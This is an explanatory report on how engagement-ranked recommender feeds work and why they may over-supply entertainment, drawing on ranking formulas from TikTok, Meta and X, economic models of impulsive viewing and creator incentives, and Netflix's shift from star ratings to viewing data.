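# Why engagement-ranked feeds favour entertainment, and what changes when the ranking objective changes

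## How a feed decides what to show, and what "too much entertainment" means

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items (videos, posts, songs, films, articles) for a particular person. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, and recommenders now supply much of what people see on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Most of these systems order items by how the viewer is likely to react. Their designers have to choose which reactions count, such as clicking, watching to the end, liking or giving a high survey rating, and that choice affects what kinds of content people see.

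Critics have long argued that feeds ranked by clicks and viewing time show more entertainment, and less news and education, than viewers would choose on reflection or than an editor or a public broadcaster's charter would allow. The obvious reply is that people watch comedy because they like it. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how a feed works and what "more" means.

### From a billion items to a screenful

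The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process into four stages. The company first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough procedure then gathers candidates from what remains, slower models score each candidate, and a last pass reorders the scored candidates. On YouTube, the gathering stage reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

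Meta (2023) describes how it gathers candidates for Explore, the Instagram page where people look for new things. One neural network turns what the company knows about a user into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each item. Meta trains the two networks so that the lists are close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, plays, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The items whose lists are closest to the user's become candidates. Predicted engagement therefore helps determine which items are scored at all, and an item that isn't selected at this stage never gets a score, however much the viewer might have valued it.

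Heavier models then estimate how likely the viewer is to react to each remaining candidate in several ways. They work mostly from past behaviour, using data on how similar people responded to similar items, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about this step. It first released the code for its current "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The version that X (2026) published in May lists fifteen predicted reactions, including liking a post, lingering over it and muting its author.

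These predictions are not very accurate for any single post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, which is what matters for the mix of content, because even a slight tilt towards comedy adds up to a large amount of it across millions of screens.

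### The value formula

To rank items, a feed has to combine the dozen or more numbers its models produce for each item into one score. The usual method is a weighted sum. The system multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the items by their totals. This sum is the value formula, and the quantity that engineers set the system to maximise is its ranking objective. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of weighting as decidedly the most common approach in practice.

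The best-known specimen is TikTok's. In 2021 an employee leaked an internal document titled "TikTok Algo 101" to the *New York Times*. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine, Gizmodo reported, and said that its purpose was to explain the system to less technical staff. The formula in it, as *What Makes TikTok Tick* reproduces it, runs:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

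The newspaper left the symbols undefined, but the natural reading is that P stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value that TikTok assigns to that reaction. A video's score is then the chance of a like times what a like is worth, plus the same for a comment, plus the expected playing time times what a second is worth, plus the chance of a play times what a play is worth. Nothing in the sum refers to the video's subject, or to whether the viewer was glad to have seen it. (The document gives a simplified form, so the full system may well contain terms that this one lacks.)

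Meta's formula for Explore also adds weighted probabilities, in this case that the viewer will click on or like an item, then subtracts a weighted probability that they will ask to see less like it. X likewise gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. Meta describes the total as its approximation of the value an item brings to the user, though these predictions are a narrow measure of value. Meta estimates the probabilities from data but chooses the weights itself, and it notes that a heavier weight on likes will rank likeable posts higher.

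After scoring posts, platforms adjust the ranking. TikTok (2020) generally avoids showing two videos in a row with the same sound or by the same creator. X lowers the scores of posts by an author who has already appeared in the feed, and Meta pushes down items that its classifiers mark as potentially harmful. Companies have their own reasons to want variety. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that a less varied feed may hold attention better today but tire viewers over the following months.

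### Streaming-style feeds

Early Facebook showed people what their friends posted, while a streaming-style feed shows them what the system predicts they will play and keep playing, with little weight given to who posted it. Netflix has always been more like the second kind because it has no friends' posts to show, and social media have moved in that direction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling in Meta's favour, that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Video takes up most of the time on both. TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time on the app in its For You feed, which the company assembles by predicted interest.

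Following an account has some effect on a TikTok feed, even if it carries little weight. TikTok says that an account's follower count is not a direct factor in its recommendations, but it also tells users that following an account will refine what they see. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) compared the feeds of test accounts and found that following a creator brought more of that creator's posts. It also found that watching a video for longer changed the feed only slightly more than liking it did, so viewing time is not the only thing that shapes the feed.

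Facebook's short videos, called Reels, show the same mixture. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions. Seven concern watching, such as how long the viewer will watch, whether they will finish the video, and whether they will go on to the next one. Most of the ten use information about a video's author as evidence of what the viewer will watch, but nothing in the list favours a video simply because it comes from a friend.

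### Engagement and retention

Retention means that people come back to a service on later days or weeks. Companies usually track it by counting daily active users, the number of people who open the app on a given day. Retention is easily confused with engagement because someone who watches for an hour tonight will often return tomorrow. But someone who spends the evening clicking on disappointing headlines is also highly engaged, and may not return.

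When engagement and retention conflict, management generally prefers retention. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms would give up substantial engagement for more daily users, and observes that most listed platforms report active users each quarter while none is known to report total engagement. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the primary goal in the leaked internal TikTok document is also growth in daily active users, with time spent and repeat visits as its main drivers. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes company records from state investigations in which an employee said the aim of a screen-time tool was to "contribute to DAU [daily active users] and retention". Both measures matter for advertising, since returning users supply the attention that most of these companies sell.

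It is hard to rank by retention directly because nobody can observe it for a single item. If a woman watches forty videos on Monday and opens the app again on Thursday, nobody can tell which video brought her back. Cunningham notes that an item's effect on retention can only be inferred from experiments. Engagement, such as a click or the time spent on an item, can be observed immediately for every item, so a model can learn from it and a formula can add it up.

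Retention instead affects the ranking through the choice of weights. A company tests different weights on different groups of users and compares how often each group returns. Jeunen and colleagues, who worked at the Indian social media company ShareChat, automate this with a method that learns which weights most improve a "North Star" metric, such as long-term retention or growth. Tuning weights on live users is slow. Meta reports that its live tuning sometimes takes more than a month to settle, and that a quicker method using past data works only when those data predict live results well.

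There is evidence that ranking by engagement does increase retention. Cunningham reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically show more daily use in the long run than people with unranked feeds, by single-digit percentages, and spend more time, by double-digit percentages. Published tests on Facebook and Instagram support the claim about time, but they did not report daily use, so that claim rests more on Cunningham's word. Cunningham also concedes that most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which one a company is optimising for.

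### Four items and three objectives

The order of a feed depends heavily on the ranking objective, as an invented example shows. A service ranks four items for one viewer: a clickbait video, a comedy sketch, a news report and a language lesson. For each item, the system has a predicted chance of a click, the average number of seconds watched after a click, and the share of viewers who would rate the item highly afterwards.

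| Item | Chance of click | Seconds watched | Rated highly | Expected watch time | Watch time × high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.40 | 10 | 10% | 4 s | 0.4 |
| Comedy | 0.25 | 120 | 40% | 30 s | 12 |
| News report | 0.20 | 45 | 60% | 9 s | 5.4 |
| Language lesson | 0.10 | 200 | 80% | 20 s | 16 |

The same four items rank differently for the same viewer depending on the objective. Ranking by clicks puts clickbait first and the lesson last. Expected watch time is the chance of a click multiplied by the seconds watched after it, since no click means zero seconds. Ranking by expected watch time puts comedy first with 30 seconds, the lesson second with 20, and clickbait last. Multiplying expected watch time by the share of high ratings puts the lesson first, with a score of 16 to comedy's 12.

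Could the company reach that last result by adjusting weights on behaviour alone? Take the TikTok formula without likes and comments, which leaves a value for a play and a value for a second of playing time. Clickbait leads as long as a play is worth more than about 173 seconds of viewing. Below that rate comedy leads, and it goes on leading however little a play counts for. Comedy beats both the lesson and the news report on clicks and on expected watch time, so no positive weights on those two quantities can put either of them first. It takes a different kind of information, here a rating. (Few viewers ever fill in a survey, so a company that wants ratings for everybody has to predict them with a survey model, a model trained on the few answers it has.)

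The news report ranks third under all three objectives. People rate it highly, but it lasts only 45 seconds, and any objective that counts seconds puts short items at a disadvantage, even when they are useful. If the objective were clicks multiplied by high ratings, the report would rank first, with 0.12 against 0.10 for comedy, 0.08 for the lesson and 0.04 for clickbait. Including a survey in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank for news, or for any other content someone may want to protect. Third place matters because people don't read to the end of their feeds. Instagram found in 2016 that users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

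### What counts as entertainment

In this report, entertainment means content whose main use is to amuse, excite or divert, rather than to inform, teach or keep people in touch with each other. This definition works for typical cases but poorly for borderline ones. A satirical monologue about the budget is a joke, but it may also be the only account of the budget that some of its audience hear that week. A true-crime documentary is factual, but people watch it much as they watch a thriller. A sports channel may post both matches, which are entertainment, and coverage of a doping inquiry, which is arguably news.

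These cases are common enough to change the totals. Suppose a feed contains four comedy sketches, two football highlights, one satirical monologue, one true-crime documentary and two news reports. Someone who counts only the sketches as entertainment will find 40%, and someone who counts everything except the news reports will find 80%. Both figures are correct under the definitions used. Researchers can still make comparisons within one study if they label both sides by the same rule, but they usually can't compare percentages between two studies.

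The choice of unit also matters. In the example above, comedy is one of the four items in the catalogue. If all four were shown equally to everyone, with no ranking, comedy would still take 30 of the 63 expected seconds, or 48% of viewing time. Comparing that with comedy's 25% share of titles would show an excess that no recommender produced.

### More than what?

A feed over-supplies a kind of content when it shows a larger share of it than a named baseline would give. At least four baselines are in use, and each has problems.

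The simplest baseline is the share of the service's whole catalogue that is entertainment. This can be counted for a broadcaster's library, but it is harder for YouTube, which has billions of videos. It is also hard to see why the mix of all uploads should be the right mix to show people. The catalogue also depends on the ranking, because creators make more of what the feed rewards. A system that favours entertainment will in time fill its own catalogue with it, so the measured excess will shrink even though the ranking still favours entertainment.

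A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, uses no ranking model, but it is a flawed baseline for judging how much entertainment is too much. It favours whoever posts most, and Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* warns that users who want a large audience will flood such a feed to stay at the top. Its effect on the mix of content also varies between tests. Cunningham reports that in 2020 experiments, switching to chronological order raised the share of political content by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, the share of politics seems to have fallen. A service like Netflix, where users don't follow each other, has no chronological feed to use as a baseline.

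Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. It comes closest to the critics' point that viewers get something other than what they would choose. But the answers depend on how the question is worded, and Cunningham describes platforms trying several wordings and keeping the one whose results best match the company's own measures of objectionable content. Platforms have also often been disappointed to find that users speak quite well of material the company would like to show less of.

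A public mandate is a different kind of standard because it does not depend on what viewers want. A law or charter may require a broadcaster to inform and educate as well as entertain. A recommender that ranks informative and educational programmes low then works against that duty, even if every viewer is content. However, mandates seldom specify what percentage of programmes should serve each purpose, and most commercial platforms have no mandate.

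The same feed can show too much or too little entertainment, depending on which of the four baselines is used. In a hypothetical but plausible feed, 60 of every 100 items shown are entertainment. If entertainment makes up 70% of the catalogue, the feed under-supplies it by ten points. If a chronological feed would have contained 55%, the feed over-supplies it by five points. The excess is 15 points if users say they want 45%, and ten if a charter reserves half the output for information and education.

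Some people would reject all four and take viewing itself as the baseline. They would say that what people watch is the best evidence of what they want, so a feed that ranks by predicted viewing can over-supply something only when its predictions are wrong. The court in the Meta case leaned this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, it read the shift from friends' posts to strangers' videos as a response to consumer preferences and gave little weight to surveys, which it thought mostly tracked the tone of press coverage. But those surveys asked how people felt about Meta's apps, not what they would like to see in them. Using viewing as the baseline is coherent and may often be right, but it assumes that people's clicks match their considered wishes, which is not the case in some models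 of divided preferences.

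## Why ranking by behaviour can favour entertainment

People often do things in the moment that they would not choose on reflection, and a recommender that learns from behaviour can't easily distinguish these actions from considered choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically. It starts with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps, which the host then refills. The guest may be delighted or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away, but the host sees the same empty bowl in either case. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted a refill.

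Kleinberg and colleagues model a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The model leaves out advertising revenue, so anything that goes wrong in it comes from treating what users do as what they want.

### A session with two selves

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's interests count as the user's real ones. Items arrive one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

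- v is the value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this span.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the time of one item on something else.

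At the start of a session the user gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring nothing and cost W each. Adding these together gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

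If the net value is negative, a user who expects this stays away, so the session length is zero. Suppose q is 0.9, v is 2 and W is 1. The user then gets ten useful items on average, and the rest depends on how moreish the content is.

| Moreishness (p) | Useful items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
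| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

The session in the bottom row would last 29 items, but a far-sighted user would never start it. If engineers test increasingly moreish versions of the feed, they see sessions grow from 11 items to 19 and then to 20, and each change looks like an improvement until the user stops using the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly when the user's net value has fallen to zero. They connect this result to people who announce that they are deleting an account, who are often among the heaviest users.

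A longer session can also mean a better service. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises to about 0.944, the user gets 18 useful items and one unwanted one. The session is again 19 items long, but it is worth 17 instead of 1. A company that looks only at session length can't tell these cases apart.

### When more engagement makes people better off

A company can't set p, q and v directly. It can change features it sees, such as a video's topic, length or format, which changes all three hidden quantities at once. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term content manifold for the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content makes possible. Whether pursuing engagement helps users depends on the shape of that set.

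In the simplest favourable case, nothing is moreish, and the company can only make its content more valuable and interesting for longer. The longest sessions are then also the best ones. A more realistic assumption is that gripping content is often good as well. Let each item's value be 2 + p, so that value rises with moreishness, and keep the other numbers as before. With no moreishness, the user watches ten items and gains 10. Raising p to about 0.68 lengthens the session to 12 items and increases the gain to nearly 15. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but the gain shrinks, reaching zero at almost 30 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what users want only until the gain peaks, even though session length rises smoothly throughout.

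Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or has a longer span and less value per item. Ranking by watch time can therefore fail users even when the content isn't entertainment, for example by favouring a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising what users gain.

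### Is entertainment more moreish?

So far the model does not distinguish entertainment from other content. It supports the critics' charge only if the extra moreishness of entertaining items outweighs their extra value.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a random mixture of genres behaves like a single source with the average p, q and v. Suppose that a service offers language lessons with a p of 0.5 and comedy with a p of 0.95, both with the same q, v and W as in the table. The user gets the most value, 9, from a feed of lessons alone, but the longest sessions come from a feed that is 91% comedy, which is worth 0 to the user.

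Now suppose each comedy item is worth 3 to the user and each lesson 2. The user's best feed is about 64% comedy and is worth nearly 13. An all-comedy feed produces the longest sessions, at 29 items, but is worth only 1. So people may want mostly entertainment and still get too much of it. But if comedy were no more moreish than lessons, ranking by session length would not favour it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing this by switching on autoplay and watching which genres gain most. If celebrity gossip gained much more than science videos, a company could conclude that gossip is more moreish. The researchers also suggest asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. For content whose p is higher than its q, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer. The paper reports no data from either test.

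The nearest evidence comes from research on regret. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, through 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers included both in one analysis, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. This roughly fits the model, in which users lose out from unwanted items rather than from long sessions as such. However, people reported the gap themselves after each session, and someone who already regrets an hour on Instagram may be more likely to say they had meant to stay ten minutes.

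Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues review also suggest a conflict between impulse and intention. Hofmann and colleagues collected 7,827 reports of desires from 205 adults. Desires for media were among the most common, clashed with other goals more often than most, and were harder to resist than many others. Lukoff and colleagues looked at 86,402 sessions of app use and found that passive browsing of social media felt least meaningful, and that the length of a session made no difference to how meaningful it felt.

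None of this separates comedy from news. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) comes a little closer, because it recorded what was on the screen. Over a week, 17 people let an app take screenshots every five seconds during a sample of their phone use, and each evening they rated how much they regretted each session. They regretted viewing recommended content and comments the most. But the researchers sorted the 34,313 social media screenshots by activity, such as searching, messaging or viewing recommendations, rather than by subject, so a recommended comedy clip and a recommended war report went into the same category.

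In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined what people engaged with, classified by the reliability of the source. Their young American participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable outlets. Only four of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed no such gap. The researchers excluded those four and analysed 20 of the rest, so their results can't show how widespread the gap is. When asked to put together an ideal feed for an imaginary person, participants put accuracy and variety first but weighed these against material that the person would find engaging.

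People can also overconsume things other than entertainment. They scroll through bad news late at night against their better judgement, and language lessons can be hard to stop too. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, has given a talk called "How to Make Learning as Addictive as Social Media". It seems plausible that entertainment is harder to stop on average, since a joke takes little effort and is enjoyable immediately, but research on regret has mostly measured whether people consume more than they intended and has rarely compared genres.

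### Perhaps people want it

A simpler explanation is that feeds are full of entertainment because people like it, and many open these apps for it. In *Regulating Social Media* (2025), a survey about Nepal's TikTok ban, two thirds of participants said they used TikTok mainly for entertainment, while 14% named the next most common purpose, discovering products.

Defenders of this view can also question whether people's reflective preferences deserve more weight than their behaviour. Someone who tells a researcher that they want more documentaries may be describing who they would like to be, or trying to make a good impression. Their choice to spend an hour watching a comedy after work may be better evidence of what they want, because praising documentaries takes no effort. Regret isn't decisive either, because people can feel guilty about rest that did them good. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge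 that a person could be described as having two conflicting sets of preferences. They choose to treat the reflective set as the real one, and their conclusions about welfare depend on that choice.

The model provides another argument for this side. A far-sighted user comes back only if the visit is worth something on balance, so people who return day after day must be better off with the feed than without it. This is a strong argument against the view that feeds simply make their users worse off, but a much weaker defence of the mix of content, because a feed worth 1 keeps its users just as a feed worth 13 does.

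Ranking by behaviour also relies on people knowing what to expect from a feed. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. The feeds may have had about no net value for them, or they may have misjudged that value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a follow-up model in which users' foresight varies. Users can try to steer the algorithm by choosing what to engage with, and whether this works depends on how much weight they give to the future.

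A feed's value also depends heavily on what the person would otherwise be doing. A feed with a p of 0.95 was worth −9 to someone whose alternative was worth 1 per item. For someone stuck at a bus stop, with an alternative worth 0.2, the same feed is worth about 14. Ahmed and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in regret, which was higher at night and after people had used a productivity app.

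*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models each item as having enrichment, its real worth to the user, and temptation, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted mix of the two, and the options always include something off the platform, so a service that recommends only the most enriching items can fail badly. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's postal service, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

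They tested several ways of recommending on 1,000 simulated users. When the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less worthwhile, such as online gambling, ranking by clicks served users better than ranking by enrichment alone, because cat videos kept them from gambling. When the alternative was something like revising for an exam, ranking by clicks mostly did harm, and the best recommendation was something worthwhile but dull enough that the student went back to work. A ranking that accounted for both temptation and the alternatives did best throughout.

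Anwar and colleagues built a weak negative relationship between enrichment and temptation into their artificial catalogue, so their simulations can't settle whether worthwhile items are less tempting in real life. They also say that their model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where an item is over almost as soon as it appears. Still, the dependence on alternatives is hard to avoid in any such model. "People want it" is a good reason to show entertainment to someone waiting for a bus but a poor one the night before an exam, and a company that sees only clicks may not know which situation a user is in.

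### Counting plays without counting how much people care

Ranking by behaviour can go wrong even if everyone has perfect self-control, because a play counts the same whether the viewer was mildly amused or will remember the film for years. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies what happens when most users prefer popular content, a minority prefer niche content, and the platform has to infer each user's preference from their choices.

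In an invented example, a service has 100 new viewers, ten of whom love documentaries. Everyone plays a comedy half the time it is offered. The ten enthusiasts play a documentary 60% of the time it is offered, and the other 90 viewers never do. If the service offers everyone a comedy, it gets 50 plays. If it offers everyone a documentary, it gets only six plays, 44 fewer, but it identifies six of the enthusiasts. Offering those six viewers documentaries instead of comedies then adds 0.6 plays per round, so the service needs 74 rounds to make up the 44 plays it lost.

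Suppose, though, that an enthusiast gets five times as much value from a documentary as anyone gets from a comedy. The trial round then yields a value of 30 instead of 50. In each later round, the six enthusiasts together gain 15 more than they would have from comedies, which makes up the loss of 20 within two rounds. Someone who counts value would therefore run the trial at once, even though someone who counts plays would probably never run it.

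Besbes and colleagues prove that when few enough users love niche items, the policy that maximises engagement never shows them. This differs from the popularity default, in which a recommender falls back on widely liked items because it knows little about a viewer. Here, learning more isn't worthwhile for the platform. They also found that offering niche items alongside popular ones remedies this with little loss to the majority. For a platform that values the future almost as much as the present, this brings both engagement and users' total benefit close to the highest level any policy could reach.

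That result comes from a simplified model, and the remedy might have larger drawbacks in a real service with thousands of overlapping tastes. The link to entertainment is also loose, since niche content includes obscure horror films and popular content includes the weather forecast. But where most people mildly like entertainment and a few love a subject such as chemistry or local politics, Besbes and colleagues offer a reason for the over-supply of entertainment that doesn't require anyone to be weak-willed. Their result also challenges the view that plays reveal what people want, since plays may show which item a person prefers but give little indication of how much it matters to them.

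### What creators learn to make

All the models so far assume that the available content is fixed, but creators make more of what the feed rewards. Clementson makes this point about misinformation in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), but it applies to any content that creators can adjust.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models competition between creators as a game. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which viewers like, and into gaming tricks, which viewers dislike. A sensational title is one such trick. In a version of the model for watch time, the trick is moreishness, a concept taken from Kleinberg and colleagues. Both quality and tricks raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. The platform shows each viewer the most engaging item they will accept, and viewers reject anything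 that leaves them worse off than not watching.

Ranking by engagement still rewards quality because viewers leave when a video is worth less than zero to them. Suppose that a video made with no effort is worth 1 to a viewer, that each unit of quality adds 1, and that each unit of tricks subtracts 1. A creator can add one unit of tricks to that video before viewers leave, but adding three requires two units of quality. Competition pushes creators to add more of both, so the items with the most tricks also have the most quality, as when an excellent documentary has a lurid title. This is the main result of Immorlica and colleagues.

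In the example, viewers end up with a net value of zero because all the added quality goes toward making the added tricks tolerable. If the platform recommended acceptable videos at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and viewers would get the value of 1 that a plain video provides. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are all alike and plain content has some value, ranking by engagement always leaves viewers worse off than random recommendations. When viewers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for them than random recommendations. It is better in some cases with two types of viewer whose tolerance is not too different.

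Making tricks harder to produce can lower quality. Suppose being shown to a viewer is worth one unit of effort to a creator, and a unit of quality takes one unit of effort. If tricks take no effort, the creator can produce up to one unit of quality, along with the two units of tricks it permits. If a unit of tricks takes half a unit of effort, the creator can produce at most a third of a unit of quality, because the rest of the effort goes into tricks. When viewers are alike, ranking by engagement gives them as much quality as ranking by quality would, but only if tricks take no effort. Immorlica and colleagues take this as a reason for platforms to publish their algorithms, so that creators waste less effort working them out. This advice is hard to accept without more evidence, because it depends on viewers being able to see through a trick before they watch, and clickbait, which YouTube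 has had to deal with, works because they can't.

The researchers checked their main result against survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their feeds. They used the post author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The two were weakly positively correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, and an angry post may get them because it is angry.

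Quality and tricks both occur in every genre. A comedian who rewrites a sketch ten times is improving its quality, and a news channel that holds back the key fact until the end of a clip is using a trick. Creators' incentives shift the supply towards entertainment only if entertainment takes less work than reporting or teaching to produce the same engagement. That is often likely, since a reporter has to find things out and check them before filming.

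## Netflix: from predicted ratings to predicted viewing

Few companies have held as much evidence as Netflix about both what people say about films and what they watch. In its early years, it relied mainly on what they said. It rented out DVDs by post, sending each customer the next film in their online queue whenever they returned one, and it couldn't see what they did with a disc while they had it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), writing from inside the company, explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a star rating was then the main sign that a customer had watched a disc.

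In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its recommendations by 10%, and a group of computer scientists won it in 2009, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* Entrants for the Netflix Prize had to predict how many stars, from one to five, a person would give a film after watching it. These predictions did not estimate how likely the person was to start the film.

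By the time the contest ended, Netflix was also streaming films, so it could record what members played, when they stopped watching and which suggestions they passed over. FlowingData (2012), a blog about data, reported that the company used algorithms from the contest's first year but never used the final winning entry. Netflix was also changing its ranking objective. Engadget's *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations* summarised a 2012 company blog post that described an attempt to predict what a member would both play and enjoy.

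Netflix's explanation was that people don't watch what they rate highly. In an interview with *Wired* that Gizmodo quoted, the company's recommendation specialists said that people rate *Schindler's List* above silly comedies such as *Hot Tub Time Machine*, but may not want a five-star film on a Wednesday night after a long day at work. They called many ratings "aspirational". Members often said they watched foreign films and documentaries, but in practice they didn't. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings In Favor Of Thumbs Up* (2017) includes a similar example from Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice-president. Someone might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but Yellin thought their viewing was better evidence than their ratings.

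These examples come from executives and include no figures, and they fit more than one explanation of what viewers want. Someone who admires *Schindler's List* but keeps playing comedies may be giving in to an impulse, as in the model of a user with two selves. Or they may have seen the film once, thought it superb and not wanted to see it again. The mix of films a person would ideally watch over a month could differ both from the films they rate as good and from the ones they play because they suit the evening.

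Netflix already relied mainly on viewing to judge what members liked when it replaced stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down in April 2017. Its immediate problem was a shortage of feedback from its 94 million subscribers, as Liedtke (2017) reported in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*. In a 2016 test on hundreds of thousands of users, thumbs brought in 200% more ratings than stars, according to Samuelson (2017) in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*. Digital Trends reported that many members had also mistaken the stars on their screens for ratings from viewers or critics, when the stars predicted how much each member would enjoy a title. Netflix replaced these predicted ratings with a percentage "match" calculated from viewing habits.

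Replacing stars with thumbs tripled the number of ratings but made each one less informative, because a film someone loved and a film that just passed the time both get a thumbs-up. Netflix later restored part of this distinction by adding a double thumbs-up. It kept stars for a while on its DVD service, where it still couldn't see what people played.

### What people rent and what they watch first

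People who rent DVDs by post choose films twice, first when they add them to a queue for some future evening and again when they pick one of the discs at home to watch that night. Comparing these choices is a good way to measure the gap between intention and impulse. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) did this with records from Quickflix, an Australian company that worked much as Netflix did. Its most popular plan let customers keep three discs at a time for as long as they liked, with no late fees. The data cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006.

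The researchers asked 145 American volunteers to rate 60 films each, from 1 to 7, both as films they felt they should watch and as films they simply wanted to watch. A "should" film offers mainly long-term benefit and a "want" film mainly immediate pleasure. Each film's score was its should rating minus its want rating. Only 500 of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue, so the researchers worked out how a film's score depended on attributes such as its genre, age and classification, and used that formula to score all 17,258 titles. Documentaries scored much higher than any other genre, while anime, horror and comedy scored lowest. The formula explained 44% of the variation in the volunteers' scores, so its scores for many individual films must have been wrong.

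Customers kept the worthier films slightly longer. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between films) increase in its score, or roughly six hours on an average rental of 12 days. The difference was larger between films at the extremes of the catalogue. The formula predicted that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

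Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 cases in which someone rented two films in succession. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3% of the time when the first film had the higher should-minus-want score, compared with 11.3% when it had the lower score. These figures probably understate the effect, because some customers had watched the first film before the second arrived and had no chance to change their minds.

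It seems unlikely that people keep documentaries longer because they love them and watch them twice, as films with high scores were somewhat less popular, and the delay was larger among the 200 most popular titles. A better objection is that people sensibly keep a serious film until they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues reply that practice should not then change the habit, whereas the delay shrank by more than a third for each standard deviation increase in the number of films a customer had rented. But practice might also teach people which serious films they will ever be in the mood for. In a separate survey of 121 people who had watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier, 64.5% said the "want" film had been more appealing at the time, and 31.4% said they had been saving the "should" film for the right mood.

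The link to particular genres is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers predicted rental time directly from a film's attributes, being a documentary added about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. Customers kept foreign films about 5% longer and returned comedies 1.5% sooner.

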